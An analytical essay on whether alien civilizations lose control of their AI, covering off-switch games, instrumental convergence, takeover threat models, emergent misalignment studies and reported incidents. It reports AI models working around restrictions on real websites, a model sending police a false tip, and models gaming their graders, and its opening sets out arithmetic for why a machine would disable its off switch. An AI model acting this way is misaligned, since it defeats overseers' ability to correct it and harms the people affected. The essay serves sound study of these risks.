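Suppose a machine expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if its overseers switch it off, and it estimates a 10 percent chance that they will. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 90 units. If it disables the switch, using effort that would otherwise have produced 2 units, it can expect 98. The result is the same whether the units are theorems, paperclips or cured patients. A machine that pursues almost any lasting goal and understands its situation therefore has some reason to prevent its own correction.

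A machine that is unsure what its owner wants can have the opposite reason, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Off-Switch Game*. Take a machine that thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If it lets an owner who knows better stop a bad plan, the value rises to

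$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Such a machine would leave the switch working. Its deference is fragile, because it gains nothing by consulting the owner once it is certain what the owner wants or considers the owner a poor judge. But the example shows that whether a machine will resist depends on how its makers designed its goals as well as on its intelligence.

To reach every civilization, then, the argument has to show that no species manages to build powerful machines of a safer kind, or that any species which does will also let somebody build the other kind. The second claim is more plausible, because one failure might be enough. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* works out how quickly small risks add up when many actors can cause a catastrophe. If a million of them each have a one-in-a-billion chance a year of doing so, the annual risk is about one in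 a thousand, and half of all civilizations succumb within

$$\frac{\ln 2}{10^6 \times 10^{-9}} \approx 700\ \text{years}$$

If AI replaces biotechnology in the calculation, the result depends heavily on how many actors can build a dangerous machine. If a civilization allowed only ten such actors, at the same risk per actor, the result would be about 70 million years. The calculation also assumes that the first failure is final, but a single escaped machine might lose to a million obedient ones of similar ability.

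### Losing influence without a revolt

Creators could also lose control even if every machine follows its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Employers have to pay the workers they need, and rulers who need soldiers and taxpayers have to keep many of them content. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and produce the revenue, these pressures weaken, and institutions may gradually come to pursue goals that suit nobody.

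People would still have votes and property, but these might protect them less than they do now. A company with few human employees and customers has little reason to support laws that favour people, and can use its money to lobby against those laws. Voters who rely on AI to explain the news may find it hard to notice what they are losing. Kulveit and colleagues stress that losses in the economy, politics and culture can reinforce each other in this way. This could happen even if every machine obeyed its orders, because institutions may have little reason to give orders that favour people.

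Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes a similar idea from a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who thought that technological knowledge could outgrow what any individual can understand and control. People might then expand into space as passengers in systems they had created. Ivliev also describes a 2026 article by Sergey Popov, who expects civilizations to delegate more and more of their largest decisions to AI.

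The argument depends on the makers' authority having rested on their usefulness, and the historical evidence for that is mixed. Freitas puts the population of ancient Greece at five million free people and twelve million slaves. The slaves did much of the work but did not rule, while the free men kept the fighting and the decisions to themselves. If the free men had left both to the slaves, their position might not have lasted long. This suggests that makers could stop working without losing control as long as they kept force and final decisions in their own hands, though competition would push them to give up both.

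Gradual disempowerment would also have to happen to species organised quite differently from ours. McCarthy's single intelligence, for example, has no labour market or army that could come to function without it. A species might also foresee the danger and put its machines under a law that nobody could profit from changing. The argument seems strongest for societies of competing institutions like those on Earth, and nobody knows what share of civilizations are organised that way.

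### The evidence from Earth

By 2026 people had begun to observe how well control of capable AI works in practice. In October of that year, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

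These incidents fall well short of a loss of control, since the company could still stop its models and did. They do show that a machine can get past a restriction just to finish its task, without any plan to take over. They also support Wiener's point about learning of a fault in time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes a model that sent the Philadelphia police false information about a murder. The police complained that two months had passed before anyone detected and reported it.

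METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's risk report in the same month. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

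If METR is right, people are fairly safe at present because the machines are not yet clever enough to be dangerous, which is one of the reasons MacGowan and Ordway gave in 1966. Nobody is holding the machines at that level as a precaution. The companies are working hard to make them more capable, so this protection will weaken, and the proposals to slow AI down are partly meant to gain time to find a replacement for it.

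In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. This would also undermine the comparison with sheepdogs, because makers who keep the machines that look obedient may be selecting for the appearance of obedience.

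Christiano's warning is an expert's forecast and could prove wrong, but together with METR's review it makes an easy solution hard to believe in. The implications for other species are much less clear, because all the evidence comes from humans, who build their machines in a hurry and train them by a method that other species may not use. If humans lost control tomorrow, we would know that a technological species can lose control, but not whether one in ten does or nearly all do.

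### Garrett's great filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI is a great filter, a barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a lasting, visible civilization, because it develops faster than the means of surviving it. A species might create superintelligence within decades but need centuries to set up self-sufficient colonies on other planets, where some of its members could survive a disaster at home.

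Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival groups give AI a role in their weapons and defences, its speed escalates a conflict further than anyone intended, and a nuclear war destroys both the AI and its makers. In the other, a superintelligence comes to see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and eliminates them, perhaps with an engineered virus. He thinks effective regulation will be very difficult, "if not impossible", because countries have different priorities and some will bend the rules.

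From this he puts the lifetime of a communicating civilization at 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, he obtains

$$N \approx 0.01\,L \approx 1\ \text{to}\ 2$$

civilizations in the Galaxy at any time. Searches would then be very unlikely to find one, which agrees with their results so far.

The obvious objection is that an AI which destroys its makers is still there afterwards. It could transmit, build and travel, and astronomers might see it as easily as they would have seen the makers. Suppose that every biological civilization lasts 200 years, but that one in a hundred leaves behind a machine civilization which remains detectable for a million. The average lifetime becomes

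$$200 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}200\ \text{years}$$

and $N$ rises from 2 to about 100. To keep it near 2, fewer than about one in ten thousand civilizations can leave such a survivor.

Garrett writes that a post-biological civilization would be especially well adapted to exploring space. He takes the absence of any sign of galaxy-spanning civilizations as further evidence for a filter, but a superintelligence that had just killed its makers would be well suited to building such a civilization. His remark also weakens his hope that colonies would protect a species, since a hostile machine could travel to the colonies more easily than the colonists did.

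Ivliev quantifies the objection. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light needs about $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ joules, a modest amount for an industry based in space. It could cross the Galaxy in some ten million years, about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. He concludes that no old, stable civilization within reach of us ever achieved self-sustaining, AI-run industry in space. In his view, a filter must act before that point, whether or not machines cause it.

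Garrett's first disaster can meet this condition. A nuclear war would destroy an AI along with its makers if it still depended on their power stations and factories, and he mentions the end of both biological and post-biological civilization again in his conclusions. His second disaster explains the silence only if the superintelligence also perishes soon, or stays where we can't see it. If it perishes, the Galaxy is left empty, as in the worst reading of Shklovsky's warning. The universe full of machines that Dick and Shostak expect would result only if it survives unseen.

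Any surviving machines might be hard to detect. Ćirković and Bradbury's cold computers would be difficult to find, and Ivliev thinks that successful expansion would consist of small, inconspicuous probes. But if machines can fill a galaxy without our noticing, the silence is no evidence that their makers are dead. Ivliev also assumes, when making estimates, that the launching civilization keeps the authority to shut down every probe.

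## What the machines are assumed to want

Machines that outlived their makers might spread through the Galaxy or stay out of sight, depending on what they want. Dick, Ćirković and Bradbury, Shostak, and Schneider all make predictions about this and so take a position on alignment, though only Schneider discusses the subject. Anyone who expects machines everywhere to pursue the same goal must believe either that all makers want that goal and manage to build it into their machines, or that the machines end up pursuing it whatever their makers intended.

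### Four goals and their origins

Dick stated his Intelligence Principle as a law about societies, but he also applies it to the machines themselves. If it holds, he writes, postbiologicals "are driven by the improvement of knowledge and intelligence". They would study young cultures as anthropologists study human origins. They would also very probably take an interest in the arts, altruism and spiritual principles, because the machines are themselves products of cultural evolution. That last inference is weak, since human beings are products of biological evolution and nearly everyone who has ever lived took no interest in it. Dick concedes in his conclusions that nobody knows what motivates postbiologicals.

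Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilizations want efficient computation, because pleasure-seekers and achievers would both need it. They also suggest that these civilizations may prefer to leave younger ones alone, since no computer design can easily be proved the best possible and a young civilization left alone might find a better one through "dumb luck". Both wishes serve other goals, so obedient machines, rebellious machines and uploaded people could all have them.

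Shostak mostly expects the machines to be indifferent to humans, as a person is to a goldfish. Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* reports a talk in which he guessed that machines might want to simulate their ancestors, change the parameters of the universe or gather information from afar. He admitted the talk was very speculative. Intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want to simulate its ancestors, so its makers probably gave it that wish, on purpose or by accident.

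He imagines machines improving because people repeatedly tell the latest one to invent something better than itself, but he doesn't say what counts as better, and the instruction means nothing until somebody decides. If "better" means faster, a thousand rounds will produce a very fast machine with whatever goals happened to survive the process.

Of the four, only Schneider traces the machines' goals to their makers' biology. In *Alien Minds*, she singles out biologically inspired superintelligences (BISAs), whose designers began by reverse engineering brains. She thinks this kind is likely to predominate, and Conscious Entities lists what she believes we can infer about it. We could learn something about how a BISA thinks from the structure of the original brain. Its thoughts would have a language-like structure, and it might recognise an object from any angle. It might also have a global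 workspace, which makes information available to the whole mind at once. These features don't determine what a BISA would want, since two people can share all of them and still want opposite things.

Schneider is more tentative about goals. In Nautilus, she writes that some of the first superintelligences may keep biological goals such as reproduction and survival. Some might put a "design ceiling" on their own minds to stay like the species they came from. She expects self-improvement to make those without a ceiling unrecognizable. She told Motherboard that her "gut feeling" was that alien machines' goals would be very different from ours.

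| Author | Assumed goal | Where it seems to come from | What the makers' intentions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | Knowledge and intelligence | Intelligence itself, reinforced by selection | Little, though he allows that makers might program dark purposes |
| Ćirković and Bradbury | Efficient computation | Its usefulness for almost any other aim | Perhaps the final aim, but not the wish for efficiency |
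| Shostak | Energy and matter, with no interest in lesser minds | Physical needs and superior intelligence | He does not say |
| Schneider | Biological goals at first, later perhaps unrecognizable ones | Inheritance from the makers' brains | Something at first, unless self-improvement erases it |

### Intelligence without a love of knowledge

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, so it is risky to infer a machine's goals from its intelligence.

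A chess program shows why it is plausible that a machine's goal can change without affecting its ability to plan. The program searches through possible moves and picks the one that leads to the highest-scoring position. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same search looks for the best way to lose, and the program plans as well as before.

Bostrom concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence will be curious, benevolent or free of greed, even if we expect these qualities in a wise person. He also thinks a machine could be less like us than a biological alien would be. An evolved creature probably cares about food, injury and its young, and a social one may also care about its reputation, but a machine need not care about any of these.

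The futurist John Smart is more hopeful, writing in *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) that human and technological networks on average become better as they become more complex. One could defend this by supposing that a clever enough mind will discover what is good, and that nobody can fully understand what is good without wanting it. A mind's goals would then depend partly on its intelligence.

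Bostrom answers that even if moral truths motivate every fully rational being, they might not motivate a machine that is excellent at planning, which is the skill that would make it powerful. He uses an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, an imaginary man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

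But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, so Dick could reasonably reply that most actual superintelligences might love knowledge because their makers built them to find things out. Selection might also favor a love of knowledge. Bostrom allows that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, so minds with that desire should be rare among very old machines.

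That would remove machines that dislike intelligence, but it wouldn't make the rest love knowledge. Selection can also favour thinking less. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. According to the 2026 essay *What can we say about the cosmic host*, Ćirković has suggested that something similar could happen to civilizations. Intelligence, which helps a species deal with surprises, may waste away once a civilization has fully adapted to its surroundings.

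### Knowledge as a means

A machine may seek knowledge even if it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change and themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

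Bostrom calls a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims help an agent achieve nearly any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. For example, a machine might disable its off switch so that it can finish its work.

This partly rescues Dick's prediction, because knowledge is useful for most goals. But a machine that wants knowledge only as a means will stop looking when it no longer helps. Suppose that a machine can build at one of two stars. One would give it 100 units of what it wants and the other 60, but it doesn't know which is which. If it chooses at random, it can expect 80. A survey would let it choose the better star, so the survey is worth

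$$100 - \frac{100 + 60}{2} = 20\ \text{units}$$

If each star would give 80 units, the survey would be worth nothing.

A machine that values knowledge only as a means to other goals would presumably learn a great deal of physics and engineering. It would study a young civilization only while the findings might change its decisions, such as whether to treat it as a threat. Dick expects the machines to study emerging cultures "incessantly", which is much more like a machine that values knowledge for its own sake. He could answer that a machine rarely knows in advance which findings will matter, and that watching a planet would use few of its resources.

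Instrumental convergence makes Schneider's idea of inheritance harder to test. Alien machines that valued survival might have inherited this from a biological species, but nearly any machine with a long-term goal would try to survive anyway. A taste that served no other purpose, such as a fondness for the songs of an extinct species, would be much better evidence of inheritance.

Shostak's indifferent machines are less reassuring because he expects them to need energy and materials, which the Sun and the Earth could supply. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that people might be threats to a superintelligence and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". Shostak could reply that machines would find far more material elsewhere, since the Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. That is a good reason for them to start elsewhere, but it doesn't protect us from machines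 whose demand for resources has no limit.

Instrumental convergence has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible, and a weak AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal. Bostrom describes agents that would willingly change their own goals. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal.

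A more basic objection is that the thesis assumes an agent with a lasting goal. A machine that answers one question and then stops has little reason to gather resources for the next century. Also, if makers can counteract the drives, as Omohundro allows, what machines pursue still depends on how well their makers designed them.

### Efficient use and endless growth

Omohundro expects machines both to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. Ćirković and Bradbury build their argument on efficiency and expect little expansion. But moving a computer from room temperature to the coldest places in the universe multiplies the computation from each joule by at most 110. After that, a civilization that wants more computation needs more energy, and the Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If it collected the energy of 1,000 stars and used it at 2.74 K, it could do

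$$110 \times 1{,}000 = 110{,}000$$

times as much computation as it could with one such star's energy at room temperature. It would be using only one star in a hundred million.

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to assume that a superintelligence without rivals would be content with modest resources. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant resources to defend the planet and to calculate better ways of running it. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32. Each check would matter less than the one before, but the machine would carry on if it had no better use for the resources. Expansion would also take few resources to start, because a single self-reproducing probe could begin it.

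Ćirković and Bradbury assume that interstellar travel will always be slow and expensive. They make an exception for nanomachines, and the first probe might be tiny.

They have a better defence in the speed of light. Centauri Dreams describes an argument by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who thinks that fast artificial minds work best in small spaces. During one cycle of a 10-gigahertz processor, light travels only

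$$\frac{3 \times 10^8\ \text{m/s}}{10^{10}\ \text{per second}} = 3\ \text{cm}$$

so parts further apart than that can't exchange a signal within a cycle. A computer a thousand light years away would be useless to a fast mind in the middle of a thought. It could still help with work that divides into independent pieces, such as making paperclips or checking millions of possible proofs.

Bostrom also lends some support to their worry about sending an intelligent part of a civilization far away. He notes that a superintelligence unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make a break-up more likely or more dangerous.

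But a few dissenters could be enough to start the expansion. *What can we say about the cosmic host* summarises an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that splinter groups can launch their own colonies once the cost falls far enough, even if the rest of society objects. The majority might then expand too, if only to keep resources away from the splinter groups. To stay compact for a billion years, a civilization must have modest goals and also ensure that no part of it ever develops greedier ones and acts on them.

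### What trained models inherit

Researchers can now study how machines acquire goals by training AI models and observing what changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training examples presented the flawed code as material for a security class.

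Part of the explanation is what the model was like before the narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before this training, and used it to predict, to some extent, how misaligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. They also tried several training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less broad damage, but did not find a strong example.

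Two models can give misaligned answers equally often but be misaligned in entirely different ways. For instance, one might recommend dangerous medicines while the other praises tyrants. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark to measure such differences and applies it to eight models and thirteen sets of training data. The paper uses harmless training data for comparison and checks whether a model's values seem to have changed or the model has simply become less capable.

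These experiments count against the assumption that makers can give a machine a goal without changing anything else about it. They also suggest a problem with Shostak's chain of inventions, since a machine trained to be better at engineering might end up with different values and then pass them on to the machine it designs.

The findings make inheritance somewhat more believable, because traces of a model's earlier state carry through later training. But present models don't inherit in the way Schneider describes, because they learned mostly from human writing and were not copied from a brain. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests in which selected models kept a human-centred outlook even when written principles encouraged a different one. If machines can absorb their makers' outlook from text, they might absorb even the territoriality that Ćirković and Bradbury expect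 to fade, although they have no genes.

None of this shows that a machine would keep its makers' goals for long. The tests mainly record how models answer questions, which may not reveal a stable goal. In Betley's experiment, a few thousand examples were enough to change the answers, so inherited goals might not survive a single careless redesign.

### Would every failure lead to the same goal?

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers alignment and other civilizations together. He thinks there is probably a cosmic host, meaning a being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation or a god, and it may have norms. If it does, Bostrom argues, people have reason to build a superintelligence that respects those norms rather than one that imposes human values at any cost.

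Bostrom suggests several ways in which the members of a host might come to want similar things. Advanced societies with AI advisers might gradually adopt the same values, or almost all alignment failures might produce AIs that are misaligned "in the same direction". If most makers fail to give their machines the intended goals, predicting that machines everywhere will share one final goal requires assuming something like the second possibility. He offers no evidence for it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* provides slight evidence against it by describing different kinds of misalignment in small models, though such models may be a poor guide to superintelligences.

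If it were true, a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs might want us to fail at alignment too, because our AI would then share their goal. If failures instead produced various competing goals that all demanded unlimited resources, the host might prefer us to succeed, since human values seem easier to satisfy. Bostrom thinks we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies, although the expected number is the same:

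$$1 \times 1 = 0.01 \times 100 = 1$$

A machine that valued every additional galaxy equally would not care which it got.

If misaligned machines usually seek unlimited resources, then the compact civilizations of Ćirković and Bradbury are more likely to come from makers who at least partly succeeded in aligning their machines. The makers need not have solved the whole alignment problem. Bostrom suggests that giving a superintelligence a goal that limited resources can satisfy could be technically easier than aligning it fully with what people want.

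*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether the members of a host would be rational in a way we recognize, or care about distant places at all. One alternative it describes is another of Smart's theories, which draws on Dick's Intelligence Principle. Smart expects advanced civilizations to withdraw into ever smaller and denser computers, until they resemble black holes. He thinks they would refuse to send messages because contact would make younger civilizations more alike. Dick used the Principle to predict machines that roam the universe, while Ćirković and Bradbury used it to predict machines that settle at the cold edge of the Galaxy.

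## Does the thesis survive if some creators keep control?

Many species could lose control of their machines because of rivalry, machines that resist correction, or institutions that no longer need people. None of these dangers is certain to affect every species, and some species may stay in charge for a very long time. How much that matters depends on whether the post-biological thesis is about what most minds are made of or about who runs civilizations.

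### Dick's ratio with exceptions

Dick divided a thousand biological years by a total of a billion years, counting every civilization as post-biological once its machines surpass it. The calculation below, which does not come from Dick or any of the other authors, counts a civilization as biological for every year that biological beings run it, however intelligent their machines are.

Let a share $h$ of civilizations keep control of their machines and last $L_b$ years. The rest are biological for $t$ years out of a total of $L_m$. If we add up the years of all civilizations, the biological share is

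$$\frac{hL_b + (1-h)t}{hL_b + (1-h)L_m}$$

When $h$ is zero, this is Dick's ratio. The table uses his values, with $t$ at 1,000 years and $L_m$ at a billion.

| Share that keep control ($h$) | How long they last ($L_b$) | Biological share of the time | Multiple of Dick's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0001% | 1 |
| One in a million | 1 billion years | 0.0002% | 2 |
| 1% | 1 billion years | 1% | 10,000 |
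| 50% | 1 million years | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 50% | 500,000 |

Dick's figure is about right only if almost no civilization keeps control, or if those that do die out much sooner than the others. If half of them keep control, for example, that half must die out within about a thousand years.

Dick argues for neither. A biological species could meet his conditions for surviving billions of years, and obedient machines would help it do so. One could argue that biological rulers would die out sooner because they are more warlike or slower to react, but that claim would need support.

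Perhaps no civilization could keep control for a billion years. But even if every civilization eventually loses control, a risk of 0.1 percent per century would let biological rule last 100,000 years on average, and its share of the time would be a hundred times Dick's figure. His thousand years correspond to a risk of about 10 percent per century, which is a strong claim about how quickly creators lose control.

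His definition of a postbiological universe is much easier to meet than his ratio. It requires only that most intelligence be postbiological, weighted by how long each kind lasts. If all civilizations last equally long, about half would have to keep control for biological rule to account for most of the time. If those that keep control last a million years and the rest last a billion, 99.9 percent would have to keep control.

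This majority depends on machine civilizations being long-lived, however. Suppose that losing control usually ends badly, as Garrett fears, so that civilizations which lose it last only 10,000 years in total. If one in a hundred keeps control and lasts a billion years, the biological share is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^9 + 0.99 \times 10^3}{0.01 \times 10^9 + 0.99 \times 10^4} \approx 99.9\%$$

even though 99 percent of civilizations lost control of their machines.

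Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, found a similar effect in what astronomers could detect. They simulated a million technosignatures (remotely detectable signs of technology) within 1,000 light years of Earth, with durations of up to a billion years and each power of ten equally likely. Of those whose signals could be reaching us now, the overwhelming majority were long-lived. A rare kind of civilization can therefore account for most of the technosignatures astronomers could detect, if the signs it leaves last long enough.

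They also warn that the same average lifetime can describe very different situations. In the ratio above, the biological share is 1 percent if one civilization in a hundred stays in charge for a billion years, and also if every civilization stays in charge for ten million years. We could meet a biological species that has owned superintelligent machines for half a billion years only in the first case.

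### If civilizations don't last a billion years

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use the silence to limit how long civilizations last. They assume about a million Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy, each able to support life for five billion years, and suppose optimistically that every one produces a technological civilization once. With an average lifetime of $L$ years, the number of civilizations at any time is

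$$N = 10^6 \times \frac{L}{5 \times 10^9} = \frac{L}{5{,}000}$$

If humanity is alone at present, $L$ is at most about 5,000 years. With a biological phase of a thousand years, biological beings would then run civilizations for at least a fifth of the time, even if none of them kept control. Machines would still be in the majority, but the biological share would be far larger than Dick's one in a million.

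Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. Civilizations lasting up to about 100,000 years could also coexist without finding each other. If technological life is rare, each civilization can last much longer. For the Galaxy to hold no more than one civilization at a time when each lasts a billion years, only one habitable planet in 200,000 could ever produce one, which makes about five civilizations in the Galaxy's whole history. If one of the five kept control and lasted as long as the others, the biological share would again be a fifth.

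The bound does not apply to civilizations that we would fail to notice, such as cold computers at the Galaxy's edge. Anyone who argues that there are many civilizations with billion-year lifetimes has to explain why nearly all of them are hard to see.

### Does control have to pass everywhere?

Dick offers the post-biological universe as a solution to the Fermi paradox. This use of the thesis allows far fewer exceptions than a claim about most civilizations would, because a single biological species with obedient probes could colonise the Galaxy.

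Ćirković and Bradbury judge rival solutions by what they call the non-exclusivity requirement. They imagine a hundred civilizations scattered across the Galaxy, each destroying itself in a war before it leaves its home planet. They reject this explanation as too complex because a hundred unconnected causes must all have the same result.

Michael Hart made the objection more vividly in 1975, in a passage quoted in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). Hart argued that a lack of interest in space travel might explain why the inhabitants of Vega III stayed home in 600,000 BC, but not why they were still home a thousand years later, or why the inhabitants of Procyon IV and Altair IV never came either. The 2014 paper uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that one such explanation holds for every civilization at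 all times.

The assumption that control always passes to machines is open to the same objection. It has to hold for every species, whatever its biology and politics, and no species may ever win control back. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that even if 99 percent of civilizations annihilated themselves, this would do little to explain the silence. If 99 percent lost control instead, ten out of every thousand would still be under biological rule. For an even chance that none of a thousand independent civilizations keeps control, each one's chance of keeping it can be no more than

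$$1 - 0.5^{1/1000} \approx 0.07\%$$

A species that keeps control might still stay silent, perhaps because it dislikes travel or fears its neighbours. Ćirković and Bradbury allow that a "patchwork solution", combining several explanations, may be the best anyone can do. Loss of control could be one of these explanations, but Dick's solution would then explain the silence only in combination with the others.

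The requirement is also less strict than it sounds. In his 2009 review, Ćirković describes it as a principle of causal parsimony, meaning that we should prefer explanations with few independent local causes. An explanation that needs many is unattractive but could still be true.

Losses of control might also share one cause, if any mind far more intelligent than its makers is bound to escape them. MacGowan and Ordway believed something like this. The mechanisms that people have since worked out depend more on local conditions that could differ from planet to planet, such as how fierce the rivalry is or how designers specify a machine's goals.

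The migration hypothesis has trouble passing the same test, as Ćirković later admitted. He and Bradbury count a hundred wars as a hundred causes, but a hundred civilizations' wish for efficient computation as a single assumption. A defender of the war hypothesis could equally make a single assumption, that species with nuclear weapons eventually use them. The low temperature at the Galaxy's edge is a common cause because it is the same for every civilization, but the wish to take advantage of it has to arise separately in each one.

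A single early AI could also decide the matter for everyone if it escaped its makers and prevented other species from becoming powerful. Its effects would reach as far as those of the gamma-ray bursts that Ćirković prefers as an explanation. This seems to me the best way for the assumption to pass the test, but it has two drawbacks. First, the Galaxy would be full of active machines, and we would have to explain why we can't see them. Second, an early species with obedient machines could suppress its rivals just as well, and then biological beings would rule the whole Galaxy.

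### Who thinks and who decides

The thesis has a weak version, that machines do most of the thinking in the universe, and a strong version, that machines, or beings who have merged with them, run most civilizations. The weak version can be true even if no species ever loses control of its machines, because obedient machines can outnumber their owners. Dick needs only the weak version to call machines the predominant intelligence, but he needs the strong one to explain why we have detected no signals.

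Ivliev's model of quiet expansion shows what a weakly post-biological galaxy might look like. A civilization launches about one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, their number grows to between a million and a billion within a few million years. Some carry genomes or embryos, because the expansion is meant to preserve life as well as knowledge. Nearly everything a distant astronomer could find would be a machine, but the makers would keep the authority to shut each one down, although that authority may have little practical effect over such distances.

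*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Dick, reports on a June 2025 meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and contains a still more modest claim. It considers huge post-biological computers that draw their energy from the surroundings of supermassive black holes. The workshop explored the hypothesis that such minds might be an inevitable result of biological evolution, "at least somewhere in the universe". A single civilization would be enough for this, even if every other species kept control of its machines.

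Most advice about where to search still holds on the weak reading. One reason, according to Balbi and Ćirković, is that how long a technosignature lasts is almost entirely separable from the age of the civilization that made it. The walls of Cuzco, for example, have outlived the relatively short-lived culture that built them. Balbi and Ćirković's advice to concentrate on long-lasting signs therefore doesn't depend on who is in charge or whether anyone is left.

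But the advice does depend to some extent on control. The workshop's participants agreed that a mind's architecture and behaviour strongly affect what astronomers could observe. A mind that wanted to hide might send its waste heat along the jets of a black hole, away from the plane of the galaxy, though this would be less efficient. One that wanted to frighten off competitors might broadcast openly and leave a trail of enormous structures. If the machines take orders, their makers choose between these strategies.

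Even the case for cold computers depends partly on what their users want. Curtis and colleagues explain that a cooler computer does more with each unit of energy, but a compact, hotter swarm does more computing per unit of mass. A biological owner who lives for eighty years might use more energy to get an answer quickly, whereas a machine with no deadline could wait for a colder computer to finish. Owners who wanted to supervise their computers would also have a reason to avoid very large ones. Messages take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a Sun-like star, but days or years to cross one around a supermassive black hole, and with delays that long the parts might become a loose federation of separate minds.

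Predictions about the machines' motives are much less reliable on the weak reading, since obedient machines would act on their makers' interests. Dick worries that alien minds may be too different from ours for communication, but a biological species at roughly our level, with superintelligent machines to translate, might be the easiest kind of alien for us to communicate with.

Schneider's advice to keep quiet could survive, since obedient machines can also attack, but the weak reading gives no idea how likely that is.

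A count of artificial minds also leaves open what became of their makers, who could be extinct or living comfortably on their home planet while machines do their research. Shostak's claim that humans are engineering their successors requires the strong reading, that machines replace their makers, which such a count can't establish.

### Projection onto the sky

All these authors base their picture of other civilizations largely on one planet. In her 2024 article on the history of SETI, Charbonneau argues that researchers have repeatedly projected the hopes and fears of their own time onto extraterrestrials. She calls this the dark side of the "cosmic mirror". SETI scientists have used that image to express the hope that people will see what they have in common with each other when they compare themselves with aliens.

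Charbonneau's best evidence comes from the Cold War. At the Byurakan conference in 1971, the astronomer James Elliot proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explode their combined nuclear arsenals far from Earth, so that other civilizations might detect the X-rays. The physicist Andrei Sakharov suggested using a series of thermonuclear explosions as flash lamps to send simple messages. In 2022, when people were worried about the environment, a SETI symposium included talks on looking for industrial pollution in the atmospheres of other planets. Charbonneau sees the expectation of alien AI as another case of SETI reflecting the concerns of its time.

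Charbonneau's history gives us a reason to distrust confident forecasts. Since 1961 nobody has learned anything about how an alien society develops, so whatever changed researchers' expectations must have come from Earth. That origin doesn't show that the expectations are false. People who feared nuclear war had good reason to ask whether other civilizations had destroyed themselves, and polluted atmospheres may be a sensible thing to look for. Charbonneau thinks that attention to the concerns of the day helps SETI develop new strategies.

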